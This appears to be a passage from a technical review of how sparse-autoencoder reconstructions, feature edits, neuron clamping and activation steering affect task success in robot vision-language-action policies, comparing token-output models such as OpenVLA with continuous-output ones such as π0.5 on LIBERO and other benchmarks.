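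A continuous policy's success also depends on the number of active SAE features. Grant and colleagues varied this number for $\pi_{0.5}$ at two layers, with 30 attempts per layer in each suite. With 128 active features, the policy succeeded in 205 of 240 attempts (85%), about the same as its 86% without an SAE. With 32, it succeeded in only 109 of 240 (45%), against 88% without an SAE. The worst results were at layer 11, where success with 32 features fell to 8 of 30 attempts on both LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Long. The policy and its output format did not change between these runs, so a less detailed reconstruction was enough to cut its success rate by about half.

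Feature edits produce a similarly wide range of results among continuous policies. Scaling selected features by −3 reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by 84 points but OFT's by only 6. Scaling by 9 reduced GR00T's success by 68 points, while scaling by 5 reduced SmolVLA's by 3. The doses and features differ, so these numbers do not rank the models, but they show that continuous outputs alone don't make a policy robust. Robustness to one intervention also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. SAE reconstruction barely reduced SmolVLA's success, yet removing a single feature left its success unchanged in only 28% of the cases that Grant and colleagues tested, compared with 92% for OFT.

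### Where the two models diverge

If the original OpenVLA and OFT have similar activations at an early layer, a similar error there should have similar immediate effects, so the large difference in task success must arise later. Grant and colleagues showed both models the same 50 images per suite and measured the cosine similarity between their average activations at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

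| Layers | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 |
| 16–28 | falling from 0.997 to 0.980 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 |

A similarity of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of less than 3 degrees, and the values at the last layer to angles of 20 to 24 degrees. Training data alone is unlikely to explain the difference at the last layer, because when Grant and colleagues compared four OFT models, each trained on a different suite, the similarity there was between 0.973 and 0.992.

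These measurements suggest that the cause is near the output. The original model failed with an SAE at any of layers 1 to 15, where its average activations were nearly identical to OFT's. The failure is therefore unlikely to come from a fundamental difference in how the two models represent a scene.

Average activations can hide important differences, though. Suppose that each model's average has a shared component of length 100 and a component of length 3 that is specific to the model, and that the two specific components are at right angles to each other and to the shared one. The cosine similarity is then

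$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.9991$$

The similarity is above 0.999 even though the specific components have nothing in common. Averaging over images also removes the differences between images, which a robot needs to choose a movement. If the averages include every token position, the many image positions would outweigh the few action positions.

The measurement also compares undisturbed models, so it doesn't show how their later layers respond to an error. Two models can have the same activations at layer 8 while one amplifies a given error and the other cancels it, because the response depends on the weights and attention patterns of all the later layers. In OFT, both the weights and the attention patterns of those layers have changed.

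### Parallel decoding and action chunks

Kim and colleagues turned OpenVLA into OFT with three main changes: parallel decoding, action chunks and regression to real numbers. OFT receives 56 empty action slots, for seven dimensions at each of eight time steps, and fills them all in one pass. This required letting the slots attend to one another in both directions instead of only backwards.

Each change could affect how an error spreads. In an attempt of 200 time steps, the original OpenVLA runs 1,400 times, once for each token. OFT produces the same 1,400 numbers in 25 passes. An SAE in the original model therefore adds an error in each of the seven passes before the arm moves, and later passes also take in any wrong tokens from earlier ones. OFT's outputs are never fed back into the model, so errors can't spread this way, whether the outputs are tokens or real numbers.

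With chunking, the policy gets only one image for every eight actions, so it has fewer chances to correct an error, which should make it less robust. But it also has fewer chances to react badly to an unfamiliar image, and it is harder to stall. If an SAE makes the original OpenVLA output a near-zero command, the arm barely moves and the next image looks almost the same. The model has no memory of earlier images, so it is likely to output the same command again. OFT would have to output eight near-zero actions in a row to get stuck this way.

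Kim and colleagues also tested an intermediate version with parallel decoding and chunks but discrete tokens. It selects a bin for each of the 56 slots by argmax, all in one pass. They compared the three versions on LIBERO using the same inputs, a single camera image and the instruction. The last column gives the results that Grant and colleagues obtained with SAEs:

| Version | Output | Decoding | Actions per image | Success without SAE | Success with SAE |
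|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Tokens | One at a time | 1 | 76.5% | 0% at every layer but the last |
| Intermediate version | Tokens | Parallel | 8 | 90.2% | No published test |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Real numbers | Parallel | 8 | 95.3% | 80.1% |

Without an SAE, OFT's success rate is 19 points higher than OpenVLA's. Continuous outputs account for about 5 of those points, and parallel decoding and chunking together account for about 14. These last two changes helped most on LIBERO-Long, where they raised success from 53.7% to 86.5%. The same split may not apply to the SAE results, which measure resistance to interventions rather than ordinary success. But Grant and colleagues attribute the difference in those results to the output format, and parallel decoding and chunking could have caused it.

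Putting an SAE into the intermediate version would separate these causes. Its bins can shift just as they do in the original OpenVLA, but a shifted token can't affect the others, because none of them is an input to another. There are three informative outcomes:

- If success fell to about 0%, shifted bins would be enough to cause the failure, and neither compounding over seven tokens nor the lack of chunks would be necessary.
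- If success stayed near OFT's 80%, token outputs alone would not be the problem. The failure of the original model would have to come from sequential decoding, from acting on one time step at a time, or from a combination of these with tokens.
- If success landed well between the two, both the output format and the other changes would matter.

The test would need a new SAE trained on the intermediate version's activations, with the same location and number of active features as the SAEs for the other two models. Adding random errors of equal relative size to all three models would be a useful control, since SAEs can miss different information in different models. The test still couldn't separate two aspects of discretization, because the intermediate version both selects among bins and learns from a loss that ignores the distance between them.

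Two other tests need no retraining. Researchers could have OFT execute only the first action of each chunk before it receives a new image. If its success then collapsed with SAEs but held up without them, chunking would be a major part of the explanation. They could also round OFT's real-valued outputs to 256 bins. This would probably have little effect, because the rounding errors are small. If so, the number of available commands would not be the problem. The remaining possible explanation within the output stage would be that OpenVLA scores each bin separately, which allows a small internal change to select a distant bin.

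## Layer-by-layer tests on OpenVLA and π0.5

Jin and colleagues ran the same kind of reconstruction test as Grant and colleagues. For OpenVLA, they also reported the success rate without an SAE, the number of attempts and where the reconstruction enters the model. Their continuous policy is $\pi_{0.5}$, which has less in common with OpenVLA than OpenVLA-OFT does. In a second set of tests, they edited single features and kept the reconstruction error out of the model. In these tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ was often more fragile than OpenVLA.

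### Success with reconstructed activations

In $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the camera images and the instruction, and the action expert attends to PaliGemma's intermediate results.

Jin and colleagues chose four layers of OpenVLA and four layers of each part of $\pi_{0.5}$. They trained a separate SAE for each layer and LIBERO suite, 48 in total, on activations from 50 attempts per task. They then replaced the residual stream after the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the policy ten times on each task. The four suites have ten tasks each, so each success rate with an SAE comes from 400 attempts.

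| Model part | Layer | Variance explained | Features ever active | Success without SAE | Success with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.911 | 94.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 0.999 | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 0.998 | 3.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 (last) | 0.995 | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ PaliGemma | 0 | 0.982 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ PaliGemma | 5 | 0.987 | 100.0% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
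| $\pi_{0.5}$ PaliGemma | 11 | 0.963 | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ PaliGemma | 16 | 0.996 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 0 | 0.997 | 40.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 5 | 0.997 | 14.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 11 | 0.984 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 17 (last) | 0.959 | 96.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

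The 0.2% at OpenVLA's layer 24 corresponds to one success in 400 attempts. At layer 31, results varied widely between suites. The robot succeeded in 67% of attempts on LIBERO-Spatial, which leaves an average of about 24% for the other three suites.

The contrast held when Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs with different random seeds for the last layer of each model on LIBERO-Goal, so an unlucky SAE doesn't explain it. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76% to an average of 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between seeds, while π0.5's action expert stayed at 98%.

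The test was harder for OpenVLA, though. Every SAE had about 64 active features at a time, but OpenVLA's stream has 4,096 numbers, while PaliGemma's has 2,048 and the action expert's has 1,024. Each active feature therefore had to represent four times as many numbers in OpenVLA as in the action expert. Grant and colleagues found that too few active features could halve $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate, so this difference may account for part of the gap.

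### How the robot gets stuck

Failed attempts with OpenVLA typically ended in a stall. The model's commands shrank to almost zero, so the arm stayed in place, and each nearly identical camera image led to nearly the same command again.

OpenVLA can freeze like this without any intervention. Human demonstrations contain pauses, and *OpenVLA* reports that the model learned to imitate them and then stopped moving indefinitely at certain points. Deleting near-zero actions from the LIBERO training data solved the problem. An SAE may therefore only need to cause the first pause, after which the policy stays frozen on its own.

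Jin and colleagues attribute the first pause to reconstruction errors that shift the selected bins and compound over time, but this doesn't explain why the bins shift towards zero. The reconstruction may lose details of the scene, and the model may then fall back on its most common tokens. Bins near the middle of the range may still be common in individual dimensions, because the developers deleted an action only when all its movement dimensions were near zero. Logging the selected tokens would test this idea and show how many failures were stalls.

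Long action chunks make $\pi_{0.5}$ harder to stall. The new random noise at the start of each chunk also helps, because two identical images can then lead to different movements. Neither protection depends on real-valued outputs, so a tokenized policy that predicted chunks or sampled its tokens would have similar protection.

### Why variance explained did not predict success

The robot never succeeded with the SAE at OpenVLA's layer 16, which missed 0.1% of the variance. It did as well as before with the SAE at the last layer of π0.5's action expert, even though that SAE missed 4.1%, about 40 times as much.

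Variance explained is an average over all directions and token positions, weighted by how much the activations vary, so it can be high even if an SAE loses a low-variance direction that the policy may depend on. Jin and colleagues found signs that OpenVLA's SAEs lost such information. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether an attempt would succeed from OpenVLA's activations, averaged over the attempt. Balanced accuracy was between 89% and 98% with the original activations, depending on the suite. With SAE features, it was lower in every suite, ranging from 79% to 93%.

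The choice of positions also affects the score. $\pi_{0.5}$'s input includes positions for a third camera, which LIBERO doesn't provide, and for a longer instruction. When Jin and colleagues excluded these empty positions, the range of PaliGemma's scores across layers widened from 0.963–0.996 to 0.852–0.995. The SAEs had therefore missed up to 15% of the variance at positions that carry information, but $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed more than 95% of its tasks.

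The share of features that were ever active doesn't predict the robot's success any better. At OpenVLA's layer 16, where the robot failed, only about 1,000 of the SAE's 32,768 features were active anywhere in the data. The SAE's size may be part of the reason, since it had eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found that larger SAEs leave a far greater share of features unused. But the SAE at layer 0 was just as large and used 94% of its features, and the robot failed there too. In the action expert's layer 5, only about 150 features were ever active, yet success stayed at 95.8%.

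### Very large activations as a possible cause

A few very large numbers in the stream could explain how an SAE scores 0.999 and still breaks the policy. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such numbers in many language models, including Llama-2-7B, on which OpenVLA is built. In one example from Llama-2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The large values occur in the same two coordinates of the stream, both at the first token of the input and at the first full stop or line break.

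These large values hardly change from one input to the next. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced each value with its average, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model needs these values, but they contain almost no information about the particular input. An SAE that reconstructs them well can score very high and still lose the details a robot needs.

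Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the score can mislead. Suppose that a share $w$ of the variance lies along one dominant direction, and that the SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly. Then

$$\text{share missed outside that direction} \approx \frac{\text{share missed overall}}{1 - w}$$

Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

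The result for OpenVLA's layer 16, where the SAE missed 0.1% overall, depends heavily on $w$. Delisle and Tan measured a $w$ of 96.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. At that value, OpenVLA's SAE would have missed about 3% of the remaining variance, less than the action expert's SAE missed without harm. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ was about 99.89%, which would raise the missed share of the remaining variance to about 89%.

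No published study seems to have measured $w$ in OpenVLA, so the link is an inference, though it has some support. *See What You Are Told* (2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes both images and text, with Llama-2-7B. It found the very large values at the same two coordinates after fine-tuning on images, and some image tokens had them as well. OpenVLA's fine-tuning may have preserved them too.

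The pattern across layers also fits. In Llama-2-7B, the large values appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. OpenVLA's SAE had its lowest score at layer 0, before the large values would appear, and nearly all its features were active there. At layers 16 and 24, the scores were almost perfect and few features were active. Delisle and Tan offer a possible reason for the unused features. In three of their models, an SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features for the dominant direction whenever a token had very large values.

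Two details of the training could undermine the inference. Jin and colleagues collected OpenVLA's activations from the passes that generate action tokens. If they kept only the activations at action-token positions, the data would lack the start token and most of the very large values. They also normalized the activations. Rescaling each token separately would remove most of the inflation, as Delisle and Tan found with SAEs for GPT-2, but dividing all activations by one constant would not change it.

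Very large values alone can't make a policy fail, because continuous policies have them too. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that in a flow-matching robot policy, values at the start token were 1,049 to 3,784 times the median at every layer from 1 to 17.

A direct test would remove the dominant direction from OpenVLA's activations and score the SAE on what remains. It would require a new SAE for layer 16, because mr-cabbage's *event-sae-openvla-libero* release covers only layer 31.

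### Replacing one block's output instead of the whole stream

OpenVLA can tolerate an SAE reconstruction that replaces less of the residual stream. Jin and colleagues trained a second SAE at layer 31 on LIBERO-Spatial, using only the output of the feed-forward block.

| Where the SAE acts | Success with reconstruction | Success after zeroing one top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output | 83% | 75.2% |
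| Whole residual stream | 67% | 51.6% |

The success rate without an SAE was about 80%, so reconstructing the feed-forward output didn't measurably lower it. OpenVLA was still choosing action tokens in these runs, so reconstruction can succeed even when outputs are discrete. This result also makes it more important to know which of the two locations Grant and colleagues used for OpenVLA.

Editing at the location that preserves success also gives less control, because zeroing a feature there had little effect. Jin and colleagues therefore used the whole residual stream for their other edits. They did not report the same comparison at earlier layers, where the failures were worst.

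### Removing a single feature

For their feature edits, Jin and colleagues used residual write-back and set one feature to zero throughout an attempt.

They chose the features in several ways. One ranking was based on how sharply a feature's activity changed at key moments in the path of the robot's hand, such as a grasp or a release. Another used average activity over the whole task. They also drew features at random from those that were ever active. OpenVLA's success rates come from five features per suite and $\pi_{0.5}$'s from three, with five attempts per task for each feature.

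| Model part | Layer | No edit | Changes at key moments | Highest average activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ PaliGemma | 0–16 | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
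| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert | 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

π0.5's action expert worked normally with reconstructed activations but failed almost completely when one highly ranked feature was removed. At OpenVLA's last layer, by contrast, reconstruction halved the success rate, while zeroing a top feature lowered it by at most 19 points on average. A policy's robustness therefore depends on the intervention as well as the output format.

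Part of the action expert's collapse could come from how SAEs divide up an activation. Delisle and Tan found that in language models, several features often combine to reconstruct the dominant direction. Each of these features also points partly in other directions, and those parts cancel when all the features are active. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model, even if the feature represents nothing in particular. These features also differ from one SAE to the next.

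Jin and colleagues' results look similar. They trained SAEs with different seeds, and any two shared at most two of their top five features. Yet for three different SAEs of the action expert's last layer, zeroing a top feature lowered success on LIBERO-Goal by 67 to 89 points on average. They did not test whether broken cancellation was the cause.

Removing any single feature from PaliGemma did little harm, but when Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features at once, the early layers were more sensitive. Success averaged 51% across the suites with the edit at layer 0 and 98% at layer 16. The action expert reads from PaliGemma's successive layers, so an early edit has more ways to reach it. OpenVLA's reconstructions also did more damage before the last layer, but the same happens in a continuous policy, so the pattern isn't evidence against action tokens in particular.

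### Small edits of equal size

Removing a very active feature changes the stream more than removing a weak one, so the zeroing results mix the size of an edit with its direction. Jin and colleagues ran a separate test to control for size. At the last layer of each model, they reduced one selected feature to 60% of its value and measured the length $\delta$ of the resulting change at every step. They then made changes of the same length along other directions $v$ of unit length:

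$$h' = h - \delta v$$

Some of these directions came from statistical analyses of the activations, one was a single coordinate of the stream, and one was random. Each model attempted 20 tasks from ten starting positions. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Edit | $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, layer 17 | OpenVLA, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% [97.5, 100.0] | 72.0% [66.5, 77.5] |
| Selected SAE feature | 77.0% [74.0, 80.0] | 72.5% [67.0, 78.0] |
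| Principal component | 79.5% [78.5, 80.0] | 73.0% [67.5, 78.5] |
| Single coordinate | 83.0% [81.0, 84.5] | 71.0% [65.5, 76.5] |
| Independent component | 84.0% [82.5, 85.0] | 73.0% [67.5, 78.5] |
| Random direction | 89.0% [86.0, 91.5] | 70.5% [65.0, 76.0] |
| Difference in means | 90.5% [87.5, 93.0] | 72.5% [67.0, 78.0] |

We'd expect this if the edits were too small to overcome OpenVLA's margins, so that its argmax still chose the same tokens. π0.5's action expert has no argmax step, so the robot receives whatever action chunk the edited model produces.

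Other explanations remain possible. Jin and colleagues matched the size of the edits within each model, but not between the two. If OpenVLA's selected feature was weak compared with the rest of its stream, all the edits in that column were weak too. The layers also have different roles, although each is the last in its network. OpenVLA's layer 31 feeds a single token choice, while the action expert's layer 17 contributes to 50 actions ten times per chunk. OpenVLA's confidence intervals are also wide enough to hide a loss of a few points.

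A stable success rate also doesn't show that the tokens stayed the same. On LIBERO-Spatial, Jin and colleagues zeroed features at OpenVLA's layer 31 and measured how far the hand moved from its original path. In attempts that succeeded both with and without the edit, the average deviation was 4.47 centimetres for features tied to key moments and 1.84 centimetres for random features. Zeroing random features didn't change the overall success rate. Unless the deviation came from variation between simulator runs, the edits must have changed some tokens. To confirm absorption, researchers would have to compare the tokens on identical images.

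In a test of much larger edits at this layer, the robot's success depended on the edit's direction. On LIBERO-Object, Jin and colleagues added a vector 1.54 times as long as OpenVLA's own stream vector. The robot failed every attempt when the added vector had the direction of one SAE feature, but still succeeded in 52% of attempts when the direction was random.

The final normalization helps explain why a random vector of that size isn't fatal. The addition lengthened the stream vector from about 98 to 180, so normalization scaled the original part down to roughly 54% of its usual size. That shrinks the original differences between logits by the same factor but keeps their order. The random vector can then change the token only if it raises a competing token's logit, relative to the original top token's, by more than the reduced margin. The feature's direction evidently did so consistently,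 since the arm moved far off course and then settled in that position.

### How strength and duration change the outcome

Jin and colleagues also varied the strength of their edits to the action expert on LIBERO-Long, from removing a feature completely to leaving it unchanged. At all four layers, the success rate rose from near zero to its normal level over a narrow range of strengths.

This sharp threshold can come from the task, because a gripper that is slightly too far from a bowl misses it completely. Discrete outputs don't explain it, since $\pi_{0.5}$ doesn't select tokens.

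Measurements of the motion show more gradual effects. When Jin and colleagues amplified two features in the action expert's layer 5 by a factor of 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher in one task and 7.2 centimetres higher in another, and every attempt succeeded. The effect doesn't always grow with the amplification factor. In a follow-up with a different feature, a factor of 1.5 raised the lift by 0.9 centimetres and a factor of 2 raised it by 0.6. Removing that feature lowered the lift by 14 centimetres, and all 30 attempts failed.

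Jin and colleagues also tried feature scaling on a physical robot arm with a fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$. They told the robot to approach either red or yellow chips, and the more they suppressed features at layer 17, the farther its hand ended up from the correct chips. They limited the strength of the edits because going even slightly too high could cause large and dangerous movements.

The duration of an edit matters as well. Jin and colleagues selected 12 tasks and, for each, 15 starting positions from which the unedited $\pi_{0.5}$ had succeeded. They then zeroed one top feature at layer 17 for different periods, using the unedited attempt to decide when each period began and ended:

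| Feature and period | Success |
|---|---|
| Top feature, last 10 steps before completion | 83.9% |
| Top feature, last 30 steps before completion | 71.1% |
| Top feature, an earlier 30 steps when it was most active | 58.3% |
| Top feature, whole attempt | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps before completion | 91.7% |

The average for disturbances that lasted the whole attempt combines ten tasks that the robot failed every time with two that it completed every time. For most tasks, then, $\pi_{0.5}$ could often recover from a brief disturbance but not from one that lasted throughout. Errors can build up over time even in a policy with continuous outputs, so a gradual build-up in OpenVLA wouldn't by itself suggest that its tokens were the cause.

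A similar test on OpenVLA could separate the first error from the loop that follows. Researchers could run the policy with the SAE inserted until the arm stalls, then remove the SAE. If the robot resumed and finished the task, the stall would depend on the continuing reconstruction error. If it stayed still, the SAE would have moved the arm into a position where the unedited policy also freezes.

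## Token-output policies that can be steered

SAE reconstructions make OpenVLA fail at most layers, but other interventions have steered OpenVLA and similar policies. They have made a simulated arm cover more distance, a physical arm carry a toy lower, and a navigation model reason more often before it acts. These policies all choose tokens, so discrete outputs don't rule out steering. But most of the studies measured only how the robot moved, and few counted completed tasks.

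### Clamping neurons in OpenVLA

Häon and colleagues tested neuron clamping on a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO-Long. They selected the "fast" and "slow" neurons by hand, clamped 10 or 20 at a time to a fixed value between 2 and 20, and ran each setting ten times on each of the ten tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% farther in one setting. The difference ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one pair of settings barely differed.

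Because this comparison is between two interventions, the "fast" neurons may have sped the arm up, or the "slow" ones may have held it back. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". This matters for OpenVLA, which stalls easily, because a stalled arm would count as a slow one. The paper reports no success rates for these runs and no control with random neurons in simulation.

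A neuron associated with a word can move a robot arm even though OpenVLA never outputs the word. Each neuron's output vector also shifts the logits of the action tokens. In one group of ten "up" neurons, one had an action token among its five highest-scoring tokens. The others may have worked through later layers, which can turn a general push towards "up" into a preference among action tokens.

A second test compared "up" neurons from different depths. Those in the first half of the network moved the hand by 0.007 on average, those in the second half by 0.086, and those from all layers by 0.098. The study gives no unit, and it reports movement along the Y axis, although height in LIBERO is normally z. The gap between early and late neurons was only 0.38 standard deviations, so individual runs varied much more than the two averages differed.

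Clamping the early neurons had a weak effect, whereas SAE reconstructions before the last layer did the most damage. Clamping a few neurons leaves most of the stream intact, so later layers may cancel the change. A reconstruction replaces the whole stream, which leaves those layers much less of the original information to correct the error with.

### Height and speed on a physical arm

Häon and colleagues also steered $\pi_0$-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the policy on their own demonstrations, in which the arm carried a toy penguin at one of three heights or a toy seal at one of three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then tested the policy with six neurons clamped to 10, and compared this with leaving the policy unedited, clamping six random neurons, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction.

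Over ten attempts per condition, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect, possibly because the unedited policy already moved high and fast. Random neurons also made little difference, and changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

The height test ran in closed loop, but the speed test did not. At each step of the speed test, the researchers computed the action that every version of the policy would take but executed only the unedited policy's action, so the steered actions never influenced later steps. The researchers did not report how often the robot completed the task in either test.

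Jin and colleagues tried the same method on a physical arm running $\pi_{0.5}$, which has continuous outputs, but it did not work reliably. They told the robot to "Approach the chips" and clamped six neurons associated with either red or yellow, again with a strength of 10. Over ten attempts per condition, the hand's bias toward one colour overlapped with the bias under random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

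Differences between the two experiments could explain these results. Jin and colleagues edited PaliGemma, which influences the arm only through the action expert, and they tried to change the arm's target rather than how it moved. Their fine-tuning instructions also named the colours, so the policy had learned to respond to those words. The $\pi_0$-FAST policy had no such training for "low" or "slow", which may be why its instructions had so little effect.

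Clamping had some effect on another model with continuous outputs. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested DualVLN, which follows written directions through a building and generates its path with a diffusion policy. Promoting "forward" neurons over "turn" neurons increased forward movements by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3%, but reduced right turns by only 0.8%. This evidence is weak because the test covered only five episodes and had no random control.

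### Raising the success rate of π0-FAST

The best evidence that steering can help a token-output policy complete tasks comes from Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*. Their method uses a conceptor, a matrix that preserves the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrinks the rest. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the conceptor is

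$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

It multiplies a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda + a^{-2})$, where the setting $a$ controls how much variance a direction needs in order to survive. COAST computes one conceptor from successful attempts, $C^+$, and another from failed ones, $C^-$. It then combines them to keep the directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures:

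$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big((C^+)^{-1} + (I - C^-)^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}$$

For example, suppose $C^+$ multiplies a direction by 0.9. If $C^-$ multiplies it by 0.1, the combined factor is about 0.82. If $C^-$ also multiplies it by 0.9, the factor falls to about 0.10. While the robot runs, COAST mixes the filtered activation with the original:

$$h' = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\, h$$

The strength $\beta$ was usually 0.1 or 0.3. The change can't be longer than $\beta$ times the activation, and much of it has little effect. In $\pi_{0.5}$, $C_{\text{steer}}$ kept only about 1% of the dimensions, so COAST shrank nearly everything else by the same factor. The normalization before the next block removes most of a uniform shrinkage. This leaves the kept directions larger relative to the rest by a factor of at most $1/(1-\beta)$, which is an 11% increase when $\beta$ is 0.1.

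Miao and colleagues built the conceptors for each task from 15 attempts. On LIBERO-Long and MetaWorld, they used partly trained versions of the policies because fully trained ones fail too rarely to provide examples of failure. MetaWorld and RoboCasa are simulated benchmarks with tabletop and kitchen tasks, respectively. The figures below are for the version of COAST that applies the same matrix at every step.

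| Policy | Output | Benchmark | Success without steering | Success with COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$-FAST | Tokens | LIBERO-Long | 62% | 84% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Continuous | LIBERO-Long | 43% | 76% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | Tokens | MetaWorld | 57% | 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Continuous | MetaWorld | 57% | 81% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Continuous | RoboCasa | 40% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Continuous | RoboCasa | 59% | 75% |
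| Diffusion Policy | Continuous | RoboCasa | 32% | 45% |

The token-output policy, $\pi_0$-FAST, improved on both benchmarks, but by less than $\pi_{0.5}$. Margins could explain the smaller gains, since some edits may have been too weak to change a token. However, the policies also differ in training and starting success rate, and $\pi_0$-FAST gained more from a simpler method. Adding a single steering vector raised its success on LIBERO-Long by 10 points, compared with 4 points for $\pi_{0.5}$.

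The MetaWorld gain for $\pi_0$-FAST may be partly due to chance. Miao and colleagues say they chose the settings on the 15 initial attempts and tested them on new ones. However, their detailed results for this policy give the best success rate from a search over 20 settings, with 16 attempts each. If steering had no effect and the true success rate were 57%, the best of 20 independent results would average about 80%. Results from similar settings aren't independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but could still account for much of the 12-point gain.

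A random control would help settle this. Miao and colleagues replaced the conceptor's directions with random ones in two continuous policies, and success fell by 2 and 3 points, whereas COAST raised it by 16 and 22 points. They did not report this control for $\pi_0$-FAST.

### Opening a gripper in Magma

In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues steered Magma, a policy built on the language model LLaMA-3-8B that outputs action tokens. They compared scenes that called for an open gripper with similar scenes that called for a closed one, and averaged the difference in SAE features. Adding this difference at layer 25 kept the gripper open longer while the robot tried to put a carrot on a plate.

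This result is surprising because the method uses replacement write-back, which lets the reconstruction error into the model. The SAE was also a poor match because its developers trained it on the original language model instead of Magma. But the edit affected only the final action token. If Magma puts the gripper last, as OpenVLA does, no later token in the same action depends on the gripper token. The gripper also has just two useful states, so pushing it towards "open" can't select a slightly wrong position.

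Khan and colleagues tested one task and did not report whether the robot completed it. They also did not run the policy with an unedited reconstruction, so reconstruction error may have contributed to the open gripper. Amplifying the most influential feature also activated many others, which could affect the rest of the movement.

### Steering the choice between reasoning and acting

AwareVLN, another navigation model that Makowski and colleagues studied, is the clearest example of an intervention crossing a margin. At each decision, the model's first token determines whether it writes out reasoning before acting or outputs an action directly. It reasoned in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a lower fisheye camera.

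To restore the reasoning, they averaged the model's activations before reasoning and before direct actions, and took the difference $d$. They then added $\alpha d$ at one layer for the first output token, and tested 306 decisions with the fisheye camera:

| Strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with reasoning, $d$ | 3% | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Share with reasoning, random vector | 3% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

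Each decision involves a single discrete choice, yet the share rises gradually. This is what we'd expect if the decisions have different margins. Suppose the "act" token leads the "reason" token by a margin $m$, and each unit of $\alpha$ reduces the lead by $g$. With argmax decoding, the choice flips when

$$\alpha > \frac{m}{g}$$

If $g$ is roughly the same for every decision, the table shows how the margins are distributed. About 17% of decisions flip at a strength between 0 and 0.5, 35% between 0.5 and 1, 35% between 1 and 2, and 10% between 2 and 4. Sampling could also produce a gradual curve.

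Random vectors fail because, in the 4,096 dimensions of OpenVLA's stream, a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. At a strength of 4, a random vector as long as $d$ would push along $d$ about as much as $d$ itself does at a strength of 0.06. Few of its components in other directions affect this choice.

Makowski and colleagues then used the vector on a physical robot. The unedited model went first, and a person applied the intervention at a strength of 3 only if the model failed. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. These figures fit 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries from the 27 failures. The study had no control group in which the unedited model got a second chance, so steering may not have caused all of the recoveries.

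Here the discrete output made a small intervention more useful. Changing one token committed the model to writing out its reasoning, and the model could then use that reasoning to generate all later tokens.

### What weight quantization adds

Weight quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It disturbs every layer at once, and studies usually measure its effect on task success, so these studies test whether token-output policies are fragile in general.

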